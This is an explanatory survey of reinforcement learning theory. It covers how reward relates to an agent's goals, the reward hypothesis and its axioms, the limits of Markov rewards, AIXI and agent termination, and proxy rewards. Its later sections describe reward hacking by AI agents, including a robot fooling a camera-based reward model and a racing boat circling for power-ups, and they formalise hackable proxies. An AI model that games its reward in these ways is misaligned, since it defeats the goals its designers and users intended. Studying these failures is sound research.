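# Reward as a stand-in for goals in trained AI agents, and whether an agent can be taught about its own ending

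## Reward, goals and endings: the basic concepts

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program by scoring what it does. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment such as a game, a simulated warehouse, or a conversation with a user. A training process gives its actions a number, called the reward, and adjusts the agent to behave in ways that score higher. Designers use rewards because they rarely know how to write what they want into the agent directly. Nobody can define a helpful answer in code, but people can say which of two answers they prefer, and a short program can check whether a sum is correct.

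Researchers disagree about how reward relates to an agent's goal. Some hold the reward hypothesis, the view that a single number per step can express any goal. Others regard reward as an imperfect proxy for the goal, or as a training signal that shapes an agent's behaviour even if the agent doesn't care about it. The agent's own ending is a difficult case for all these views, because the agent can't receive any reward afterwards. Understanding the disagreement requires a few definitions and a basic idea of how a training algorithm uses reward.

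### The loop of observation, action and reward

Murphy (2024) describes the standard setup in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment produces a new observation and a reward. Whether any part of the agent reads the reward depends on the algorithm, though diagrams often show the reward as an arrow into the agent. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters.

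Training aims at the return, the sum of rewards from some step onward, with later rewards usually counted for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a warehouse robot has to carry a parcel to a shelf. Each step before the last brings a reward of −1 for the battery it uses, and the step that puts the parcel on the shelf brings +10 and ends the run. With γ = 0.9, a three-step route has a return of −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. A five-step route has a return of 3.12, because it uses more battery and the +10 arrives later. The return can also be calculated backwards from the end. After the first step of the short route, the remaining return is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so the return from the start is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2.

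Discounting keeps the return finite when a task has no fixed end, and it favours policies that reach rewards sooner. Murphy also interprets a discount factor of γ as assuming a 1 − γ chance that the interaction stops at the next step. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to an expected life of about two seconds. Training can therefore include an assumption about mortality even though the agent has never observed an ending.

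An episode is a run from a starting point to an end. In the formal model, an episode ends at a terminal state, which leads only to itself and yields zero reward from then on. Training then starts a new episode. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that designers often set a maximum length so that an agent does not get stuck in an uninteresting part of the environment, and that a run cut off by this limit is only a segment of an episode, since it never reached a terminal state.

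Many algorithms learn to estimate the return still to come and add it to the reward just received, but at a terminal state they replace the estimate with zero. Suppose time runs out when the robot is one step along the short route. If the algorithm treats this as a time limit, it can still count the remaining return of 8, and the first step is worth 6.2, whereas if it treats this as a terminal state, the first step is worth −1.

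### What a policy-gradient update does with reward

Suppose the robot's only real choice comes at a junction, where its policy takes the short route with probability 0.5. To keep the sums small, let one weight θ, starting at zero, control this probability through the usual S-shaped logistic curve, so that raising θ makes the short route more likely. REINFORCE, the simplest of the policy-gradient algorithms, lets the robot complete a run and then changes the weight:

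$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, G \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy assigned to the action *a* it took in situation *s*. The gradient term is the direction to move the weight to make that action more likely. G is the return that followed, and η is a small step size.

With η = 0.1, one run along the short route raises its probability from 0.5 to about 0.58. One run along the long route, from the same starting point, raises that route's probability to only 0.54. Trying either route makes it more likely, because both returns are positive, but the short route's return changes the weight about twice as much, so over many runs the agent comes to favor it. Practical versions reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline, typically an average return, which is about 4.66 here. The short route then counts as +1.54 and the long one as −1.54,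 so a run along the long route makes it less likely next time. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average change to the weight the same.

The training code computes the return of 6.2 after the run, multiplies a gradient by it and changes the weight. The network takes in observations and outputs action probabilities, and the return is never one of its inputs. In *Models Don't Get Reward*, Sam Ringer concludes that reward is a mechanism for selecting parameters and that the model itself never receives it.

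This correctly describes the plain algorithm, but designers can build agents differently. If a game displays the score on the screen, the score is part of the agent's observation. Some networks also take return as an explicit input. Murphy describes the decision transformer, which learns from recorded runs to produce actions given the return that followed them. To use it, an operator enters a high target return, and the network generates actions to match.

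### Agents that plan by predicting reward

Other agents do use reward in their calculations when they choose an action. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, distinguish model-based agents, which learn an explicit model of the environment and plan with it, from model-free agents, which do not. A model-based version of the warehouse robot would predict the rewards along each route, add them up and take the route with the larger total.

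Suppose the designers stop rewarding deliveries by the short route. A planner whose model includes the change computes a return of −1.9 for the short route and 3.12 for the long one, so it switches to the long route on its next run. The policy-gradient robot keeps favouring the short route until enough new runs have shifted its weights. They respond differently because the planner chooses a route by predicting reward, while reward affects the policy-gradient robot's choices only through past updates to its weights.

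Many well-known systems fall in between. DQN, the algorithm that learned to play Atari video games, is model-free, but its network estimates the return for each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The agent acts on a forecast of reward but cannot predict the events that lead to it. Everitt and Hutter add that the distinction is not sharp in theory, because a network may build an implicit model of the environment to make its estimates accurate. Knowing which algorithm trained a network therefore does not tell us everything about what the network computes.

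### Where the rewards of language-model agents come from

A language model fits the same scheme. The user's prompt is the starting state, each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and the episode ends when the model produces a special end marker. In the simplest setup, the reward is zero for every token except the last, which receives the score for the whole answer. Agents that use tools or converse over several turns have longer episodes.

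*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides the scores into two families. The older one comes from human preferences: people compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If one answer scores 2 and the other 1, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the first about 73% of the time. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Another language model can replace the human judges, following written instructions about what to prefer. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves.

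The other family relies on automatic checks. A program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs tests on code the model wrote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* calls this the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) explains that the optimisation can stay the same, with a verification function replacing the reward model.

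GRPO, the algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, shows how little information such a reward carries. It samples a group of answers to one problem, often about eight, and scores each relative to the group's average. If two of eight are correct, the average reward is 0.25, and after division by the group's standard deviation the correct answers score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely, whatever reasoning they contain. If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every answer scores zero and the rewards don't change the model.

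*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, points out that an automatic check returns the same score every time and takes almost no compute, while a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that the policy can find. But most open-ended requests can't be checked automatically, so developers use automatic checks where they can and learned reward models elsewhere. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes this split for a model that handles images and text. On open-ended tasks, a preference model supplies the score and hand-written rules correct it. A fabricated reference sets the reward to zero, and unjustified certainty brings a penalty. Developers also commonly subtract a penalty when the model drifts far from its state before this training, since otherwise it can overfit to the reward. These corrections suggest that developers do not treat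 the raw score as the goal.

### The goal, the reward and what the agent pursues

In ordinary talk, "the agent's goal" can mean any of three things. The intended goal is what the designers want to happen in the world. The reward signal is a number that a program computes from whatever it can measure. The goal that the trained agent comes to pursue is a fact about the agent, which we have to discover by studying its behaviour, preferably in situations that training did not cover.

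In the warehouse, the designers want parcels to reach the right shelves undamaged. Suppose the +10 reward comes from a pressure sensor in the shelf. The sensor is a proxy, meaning it stands in for something the designers cannot measure directly. A robot that leans on the shelf with its arm collects the reward without delivering anything. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets the reward without achieving the designers' goal.

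An agent can also learn to pursue something other than what it is rewarded for, even when the reward is accurate. Ringer recounts an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with CoinRun, a simple platform game. During training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it. When the experimenters moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran to the right. The reward for getting the coin correctly measured what the designers wanted, but it had favoured "go to the coin" and "go right" equally, because the two never differed in training. In principle, training can also produce a reward-seeking agent, which chooses actions because they bring reward, even where that conflicts with the task. Whether this is a likely outcome is a separate question.

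Everitt and Hutter formalise part of this. They give the designer a utility function over histories of the world's states and the agent a utility function over its own actions and inputs. They define misalignment as the expected difference between the two, after putting both on a common scale. For a reinforcement learner, the agent's utility is usually the discounted sum of rewards, which suits a planner that actually maximises predicted reward. For a policy-gradient network, this definition of misalignment covers the gap between goal and reward but misses the gap that CoinRun exposed. Murphy's survey, like most textbooks, says that the agent's goal is to maximise expected reward. This correctly describes the problem that the training algorithm is meant to solve, but it leaves open what a particular network has learned.

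### Three kinds of termination

Termination is the point after which an agent receives no more input and takes no more actions. The word covers events that an engineer would consider very different.

The end of a training episode only marks the point where the environment resets and the agent starts again. A robot may run a hundred thousand episodes in simulation, and its network carries over from each one to the next with its weights slightly changed. The training process records what happened before the end of an episode and can use that record.

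In a shutdown, an operator stops the running system, but its weights stay on disk, and somebody may or may not start it again. Shutdowns often happen in ordinary use, when no training process is computing rewards.

Destruction removes the machine itself, along with anything stored only there. This is easy to picture for a robot with its own computer, but less clear-cut for a language model, because copies of the weights may exist in several data centres and a fire in one would stop only the copies running there.

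In a simulation, it is easy to confuse the end of an episode with the end of the learner. A designer may let a simulated robot fall down a lift shaft, assign a reward of −100 and end the episode. The simulated robot is destroyed, but the learner just starts a new episode, and the −100 can change its weights only because training continues after the fall. If a fall destroys a real robot, it can lead to an update only if a record of it exists somewhere else and somebody uses that record to train a successor.

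The theoretical literature tends to use a single notion of an agent's ending. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define an agent's death as the point from which it receives no more inputs and takes no more actions. This definition covers both permanent shutdown and destruction without distinguishing them. A shutdown followed by a restart is harder to classify, because if the agent's memory survives, the next observation follows the last one and the interaction never formally ended. Damage is different because the agent still acts, though perhaps no longer as its designers built it to. Everitt and Hutter model an environment that can alter the agent's internals, so that a different policy selects its actions at the next step.

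### AIXI

Much of the theory about endings concerns AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed as a formal model of general intelligence. It is the purest example of planning by predicted reward. Its hypotheses about the world are computer programs, each of which takes the agent's actions and produces its inputs, meaning observations and rewards together. In Murphy's version, which looks ahead to a fixed step *m*, AIXI picks its action by this rule:

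$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_t + \dots + r_m\big] \sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m}) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program *p* that, when run on a universal computer U, reproduces all the inputs so far and then produces a particular future. A program of length ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits longer has about a thousandth of the weight. The square bracket contains the rewards in that future. In the alternating sums and maxima, the sums average over the world's possible responses and the maxima choose the best action at each later step. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected return.

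As a greatly simplified example, suppose that only two programs still fit AIXI's experience, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter has four times the weight, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. The shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for pulling the left lever and 0 for the right, while the longer predicts 0 for the left and 3 for the right. Looking one step ahead, AIXI calculates an expected reward of 0.8 for the left lever and 0.6 for the right, so it pulls the left. If it receives no reward, the shorter program is ruled out, and AIXI pulls the right lever from then on. AIXI learns only by ruling out programs in this way. It has no parameters for a reward to adjust, and the reward is part of the input that the programs have to predict.

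No computer can run AIXI exactly, because the sum covers infinitely many programs and no general procedure can tell what all of them will do. Researchers have built rough approximations, but AIXI is mainly something to prove theorems about. Everitt and Hutter suggest that a neural network also has something like a hypothesis class, a set of possible worlds it can represent, with some favoured over others. They warn against reading too much into the comparison, since networks do not update on evidence the way an ideal reasoner does.

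AIXI is also separate from the world it reasons about. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a Cartesian dualist and compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is simulating the player. Nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy, but its inputs can stop. Some of the programs produce inputs for a while and then stop, so the probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next inputs can add up to less than one. Martin and colleagues interpret this shortfall, called the semimeasure loss, as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die.

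## The view that a scalar reward can express any goal

AIXI and the policy-gradient robot use reward in very different ways, but the designers of both have to express what they want as one number per step. Nobody knows how to state a goal directly in a neural network. Before training, the weights are random numbers, and nothing in them represents a parcel or a shelf for a goal to refer to. After training, researchers can find traces of some concepts, but they can't write "put parcels on the right shelves" into the weights and rely on the network to pursue it. Designers define a reward instead, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains.

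Scoring an outcome is also easier than defining it. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) mentions a simulated robot that learned to do backflips. A person can quickly tell which of two attempts looks better, but a formula for a good backflip would have to cover the position and speed of every joint.

Learning also needs a way to compare any two behaviours. Suppose the warehouse robot finishes one run quickly but dents a parcel, and finishes another slowly without damage. Separate scores for speed and care don't determine which run the training algorithm should make more likely. Somebody has to decide how many seconds of delay are as bad as a dent, and a single reward records that decision. A single reward also keeps the calculation simple. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*,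 point out that ordinary rewards suit dynamic programming, which calculates the value of each state from the values of the states after it, as in the step from 8 to 6.2 on the robot's short route. They suggest that researchers may have chosen the usual way of adding up rewards because it made this calculation easy.

### Sutton's hypothesis and the five axioms

Richard Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, proposed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives (quoted in Taha, *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*). *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists this reward hypothesis among three assumptions that have shaped the field. The hypothesis matters because, if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and every goal amounts to maximising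 a sum of rewards, then building a good enough reinforcement learner would be enough to build AI.

Sutton left "goal" undefined, so nobody could prove or refute the hypothesis as it stood. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, supplied a definition. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. Because chance affects what happens, the ranking also covers lotteries, such as an even chance of either of two histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some length onward, the lottery over histories that it produces always ranks at least as high. A reward can reproduce such a ranking exactly when the ranking satisfies five axioms:

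1. Completeness. Of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other. A tie is fine, but a refusal to compare is not.
2. Transitivity. If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence. Mixing in the same alternative never changes a preference. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails, however the two coins are weighted, provided both have the same weighting.
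4. Continuity. If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step in front of two histories shrinks the difference between them by a fixed factor, or leaves it unchanged, and never reverses it.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility. Together they guarantee a number *u* for each history, its utility, such that better lotteries have higher expected utility. But this is one number for a whole history, and training needs one for each step. The axiom about time closes the gap. If *t* is a step and A and B are two ways of continuing after it, then

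$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big]$$

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. The warehouse robot's two routes had returns of 6.2 and 3.12, a difference of 3.08. Suppose the robot must first leave a charging bay, at a reward of −1. With γ = 0.9, the returns become 4.58 and 1.81, and the difference shrinks to 2.77, nine-tenths of what it was. Leaving the bay has made both plans worse, but it can't make the long route the better one. If γ(t) is 1, the axiom means that it doesn't matter which of two equally likely histories the extra step delays.

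When all five axioms hold, Bowling and colleagues prove that there is a reward *r* for each step such that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

for every history *h*. This is the same backward calculation that gave the robot's return. The reward depends only on the current step, and the ranking fixes it completely except for its scale. The ranking also fixes the discount, so how patient the agent should be is part of the goal. The discount can differ from step to step, and a step with γ(t) = 0 makes everything after it irrelevant, which is how the theorem covers episodes. The converse holds too: any goal that a reward of this kind expresses must satisfy the axioms. The authors have also formalised the theorem in Lean 4, a computer proof checker.

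In a second version of the result, the ranking covers what the designer observes rather than what the agent observes, and the designer sends the agent the reward. This suits the warehouse, where a supervisor may notice dents that the robot's sensors miss. Both versions assume a complete ranking of every lottery over histories. Designers never have one, and they can't use the theorem to work out what they would prefer in cases they haven't considered.

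### Which goals break the axioms

Philosophers and economists had questioned some of these axioms long before anyone applied them to reward. Ruth Chang doubts that people can always compare values such as justice and mercy. If they can't, their preferences violate the completeness axiom. Psychologists have shown that people's choices often violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person can have a coherent goal and still pursue it badly, so evidence about behaviour doesn't settle whether goals satisfy the axioms.

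Goals with a hard limit raise a more practical difficulty. Suppose the designers want as many deliveries as possible with at most one expected breakage an hour, and the robot can work at three speeds:

| Speed | Deliveries per hour | Expected breakages per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Rushing | 100 | 2 |
| Steady | 60 | 1 |
| Crawling | 40 | 0 |

Steady work is better than rushing because rushing exceeds the breakage limit. But the preference reverses if a coin flip decides whether the robot crawls instead. A mixture of rushing and crawling yields an average of 70 deliveries and one breakage, which the limit allows, while a mixture of steady work and crawling yields only 50 deliveries. The mixture with rushing is therefore better, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give an example of the same form and conclude that constrained goals do not always fit their definition of a goal.

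A critic could as easily conclude that the definition is too narrow, since engineers routinely set limits like this. The theorem is consistent with both readings, but it shows which assumption a supporter of the reward hypothesis has to defend.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem on its own terms but argues that open-ended evolution is goal-directed in a different sense from pursuing an objective. The reward hypothesis was meant to capture the pursuit of an objective.

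### A small task that no Markov reward can express

A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies what such rewards can express. In its setup, a designer, Alice, must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through reward alone. Alice can specify the task by listing the acceptable policies, ranking policies from better to worse, or ranking trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. Rankings can convey more than a single best policy. In a grid with a goal square and a fire, for example, "reach the goal quickly" does not settle whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still, but a ranking can.

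Abel and colleagues prove that, for each kind of task, some combination of task and environment has no suitable Markov reward. One of their examples has only two states and two actions and is easy to adapt to the warehouse. Suppose the robot shuttles between a north dock and a south dock, taking either the east aisle or the west aisle on each trip. To wear the floor evenly, the designers want it to use one aisle going south and the other coming back, but they don't mind which aisle it uses for which direction. With the southbound aisle listed first, the acceptable policies are east–west and west–east, and the unacceptable ones are east–east and west–west.

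A policy's return is the discounted reward from its southbound trips plus that from its northbound trips. The two acceptable policies between them use each aisle once in each direction, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Whatever rewards the designers choose,

$$V_{EW} + V_{WE} = V_{EE} + V_{WW}$$

where V is a policy's return from the start. If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible.

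Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their axiom about time. Of the east and west aisles, the better one for the return trip is whichever the agent did not take south, so an earlier step reverses the preference about what should follow. Bowling and colleagues are less troubled by another of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which an acceptable policy and an unacceptable one differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Those policies produce identical histories, so a goal defined over histories cannot distinguish them.

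The designers could also avoid the aisle problem by settling for one acceptable policy. If they reward going south in the east aisle and north in the west aisle, the robot will learn that pattern. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that a Markov reward can make any single deterministic policy optimal if the policy depends only on the current state. But they think a reward should rank all policies correctly, because training in a complicated environment rarely finds the best one. A reward that only makes the right policy optimal may still favour the wrong one among the policies that training actually finds. The limits of reward therefore look more serious if a reward must rank every policy correctly than if it only has to make one acceptable policy optimal.

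Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides whether a Markov reward exists for a given task and constructs one if it does. For a set of acceptable policies, it first calculates how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. A policy's return is then a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. The algorithm requires the acceptable policies to have equal returns, which must be higher than the return of any unacceptable policy that differs from one of them by a single action. Linear programming either finds rewards that meet these conditions or establishes that none exist. The algorithm takes polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This requires allowing any real number as a reward. If the designers can choose only from a fixed list of values, the problem becomes NP-hard, and nobody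 knows an efficient general method.

The researchers used this algorithm to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. They tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, typically in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies are a poor sample of what people want, so these figures are weak evidence of how often designers would meet the problem. The algorithm also needs a complete description of the environment, and a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

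Abel and Ho restate the 2021 theorem as though every finite environment had an inexpressible task. The original proves only that some do. The stronger version is false because an environment with only one policy has no other policy that a reward could wrongly favor.

### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate look at three kinds of task that designers might want. In the first, the agent must balance several rewards. They prove that one reward can reproduce the resulting ranking of policies only if the ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. For the robot with three speeds, suppose the designers subtract a fixed penalty, measured in deliveries, for each breakage. Steady work beats rushing only if the penalty is above 40, and beats crawling only if it is below 20, so no penalty makes steady work the best of the three. Outside a few degenerate cases,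 the same result means that a single reward cannot express a task that puts safety strictly before speed, or one that judges a policy by its worst score.

Risk aversion causes a similar problem. A cautious designer might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has a higher expected return of 5.5. Economists usually model this by applying a curve that flattens out, such as a square root or logarithm, to the total. A reward has to produce the same effect one step at a time. Suppose two steps each bring a reward of 1, ignoring discounting. The square root of their total is about 1.41, so the second step would have to count for about 0.41 if it came after the first and for 1 if it came alone, but a Markov reward can't depend on what came before. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, a Markov reward can't reproduce any of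 the standard risk-averse curves across all possible trajectories. A suitable reward may exist for a particular environment, but finding it can require detailed knowledge of that environment, and it may fail in another.

The remaining kind of task concerns what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. Skalse and Abate call these tasks modal and give the example of an instruction to always remain able to return to the starting state. An instruction to stay within reach of an off switch would have the same form. In a known environment, designers can list the states from which the agent cannot return and penalise them. But that list changes with the environment, and Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward expresses a modal task in all environments, unless the task's dependence on what is possible makes no real difference. This matters when a robot trains in a simulation and then works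 in a building whose doors lock differently.

Using several rewards at once removes some of these limits. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives each reward a minimum return and counts a policy as acceptable if it meets every minimum. For the aisle task, let each trip through the west aisle earn +1 on one reward and −1 on another, while the east aisle earns nothing on either. With γ = 0.9, the returns are as follows:

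| Policy | Return on one reward (minimum 2) | Return on the other (minimum −8) | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| East–east | 0 | 0 | No |
| East–west | 4.74 | −4.74 | Yes |
| West–east | 5.26 | −5.26 | Yes |
| West–west | 10 | −10 | No |

Miura proves that this approach can pick out any set of deterministic policies, as long as no acceptable policy behaves exactly like an unacceptable one. But the proof may need as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies, and twenty states with two actions each allow more than a million policies. The method only sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable, so a training algorithm would still need a way to tell which of two unacceptable policies is closer to being acceptable.

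### Letting reward depend on the past

Supporters of the reward hypothesis answer many of these examples by letting the reward depend on the whole history. In the warehouse example, the designers could give +1 whenever the robot uses a different aisle from last time, and both acceptable policies would then be optimal. Bowling and colleagues show that the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern are enough for a reward of this kind to exist. The reward for a step is the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far.

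In general, a reward that depends on history requires a complete record of the past, and there are too many possible histories for an agent to learn much about each one separately. With ten possible combinations of observation and action at each step, there are 10²⁰ histories of twenty steps. Letting the reward depend on history also doesn't help express goals that violate independence, such as the limit on expected breakages, because that limit applies to an average over many possible histories.

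The restriction to Markov rewards is less of an obstacle for language models. The state already contains the prompt and every token so far, so a reward on the last token can depend on the whole answer. The restriction still matters for goals that span many conversations. Suppose developers want a model to recommend each of two equally good clinics half the time. If they score each conversation separately, an even split can at best earn the same average reward as always recommending one of the clinics.

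A reward machine records only the part of an agent's history that affects its rewards. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes it as a finite automaton, a device that moves between a fixed number of internal states when specified events occur. The current state determines which rewards apply. For the aisle task, the machine needs to record only which aisle the robot used last. For a longer job, one state could mean "parcel not yet scanned" and another "parcel scanned", with the reward for shelving available only after the scan.

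### Stating the goal explicitly

Reward machines are already close to an explicit statement of the task. Linear temporal logic goes further, letting designers write conditions with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, the robot must never enter the lift shaft and must always eventually return to its charger. The 2026 work on policies with guarantees ranks reward machines below temporal logic because reward machines can't express conditions on infinite sequences of events. Subramani and colleagues instead compare which rankings of policies each method can produce, and find that each can express some that the other can't. A reward machine can give partial credit for a run, whereas a temporal-logic formula is either true or false of it.

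Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective and found none that was both more expressive than the rest and straightforward to optimise. Difficulty of optimisation can't be the whole reason reward remains standard, though, because Abel and Ho list several alternatives that go beyond Markov reward and still allow dynamic programming, including temporal logic and some forms of constrained and risk-sensitive objectives. A formal language also requires a reliable way to detect the events it refers to. A program can easily check that a robot has entered a lift shaft, but not that an answer was honest, so developers leave that judgement to a learned reward model.

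*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues that relying on reward has held back planning. It points out that nobody has found a way to break a single value calculation for a game on the scale of *Zelda* into reusable parts, even with a perfect model of the game. It proposes predicting whether each part of a plan will meet its goal and constraints, so that a planner can reuse and check the parts. This is a good reason to represent goals separately when a planner has to combine them, but it doesn't show that reward can't express the goal of the whole game.

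A more radical alternative removes the reward signal. In the early 2010s, Daniel Dewey and Bill Hibbard explored agents that maximise a utility function instead. In Hibbard's version, the agent learns a model of the world, predicts the outcome of each plan, and applies the utility function to the predicted world. A warehouse robot built this way would count the parcels on the shelves in its model, so leaning on a pressure sensor would not raise the count. But the designers would have to find what represents parcels in an unlabelled model that the agent learned itself. If they picked out cardboard boxes in general, the robot might fill the shelves with empty boxes.

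*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the reward in AIXI with a utility function over histories of actions and inputs. The function can be any continuous one, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make only a small difference. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists under this condition. Without it, there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent can press a button once and receives 1 − 1/t for pressing it at step *t*. Pressing at step 10 earns 0.9 and at step 100 earns 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, yet an agent that waits forever gets nothing. The utility function must also assign a value to histories that stop, where an ordinary sum of rewards would stop growing.

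This shows that the theory of ideal agents doesn't depend on reward. It doesn't make explicit goals more practical, because the agent is still uncomputable and its utility function covers inputs and actions, not parcels and shelves. The nearest thing to an explicit goal in current use is the instruction an operator types into a language model's prompt. That instruction is an input, not a goal the designers wrote into the model's weights. How the model interprets and acts on it depends on weights that developers trained first to predict text and then, in large part, to earn reward.

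## The view that reward is an imperfect stand-in for the intended goal

The expressivity theorems concern the best reward anyone could write for a goal, but designers train with the reward they actually wrote, which may be worse. In the warehouse, a reward for parcels on shelves would express the goal well enough, but the robot's +10 depends on a pressure sensor. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it is often more appropriate to treat a reward as a proxy for the true objective than as its definition. If they are right, designers need to know when optimising the proxy does harm.

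Researchers first encountered the problem as a series of odd results. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which an electronic circuit evolved to pick up radio signals from nearby computers instead of producing its own oscillation. In 2016, a boat in a racing game circled to collect power-ups and ignored the course. In 2017, a robot that had to grasp an object learned to fool the reward model by placing itself between the object and the camera. In 2022, Alexander Pan and colleagues studied the problem more systematically, writing flawed rewards for nine settings and finding reward hacking in five.

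### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues supplied the first formal definition. Take a true reward, a proxy, an environment and a set of policies that the agent might follow. The proxy is hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where J is a policy's expected return. Moving from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. A tie on either side doesn't count.

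Suppose a cleaning robot looks after three rooms, and the true values of cleaning them are 3, 2 and 2. One proxy assigns the rooms values of 3, 1 and 1, and a flat proxy assigns 1 to every room.

| Rooms cleaned | True return | Return on the 3, 1, 1 proxy | Return on the flat proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Second and third | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Cleaning only the first room scores higher than cleaning the other two under the 3, 1, 1 proxy (3 to 2) but lower under the true reward (3 to 4), so this proxy is hackable. The flat proxy gives every room the same value, but it is not hackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. A hackable proxy does not necessarily lead to harm. A robot with time for all three rooms does best by cleaning them all, whichever of these rewards it trains on. The flaw matters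 if the robot has to choose between rooms, or if training stops before it has learned to clean them all.

The flat proxy is less safe if the robot can also choose its plan at random. Cleaning only the first room earns 3 of a possible 7 (43%) by the true reward, but only 1 of a possible 3 (33%) by the flat proxy. A policy that cleans everything on a random 38% of days and nothing on the others has an expected return of 2.66 by the true reward and 1.14 by the flat proxy. This random policy therefore scores higher than cleaning only the first room by the flat proxy but lower by the true reward, so the flat proxy is hackable too. The same construction works whenever a policy falls at different points between the worst and best returns on the two rewards.

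Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy alike, or if one of them gives every policy the same return and so gives the agent nothing to learn from. The proof is harder for policies that choose afresh at each step, because this differs from choosing once at the start. In a corridor, for example, an agent that tosses a coin once and then walks left or right behaves differently from one that tosses it again at every step. But expected return is always a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, and this linearity is enough to prove the result.

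The theorem still holds among policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy return, so designers can't avoid it by relying on a competent training algorithm to rule out terrible policies. It also holds among policies that are nearly deterministic.

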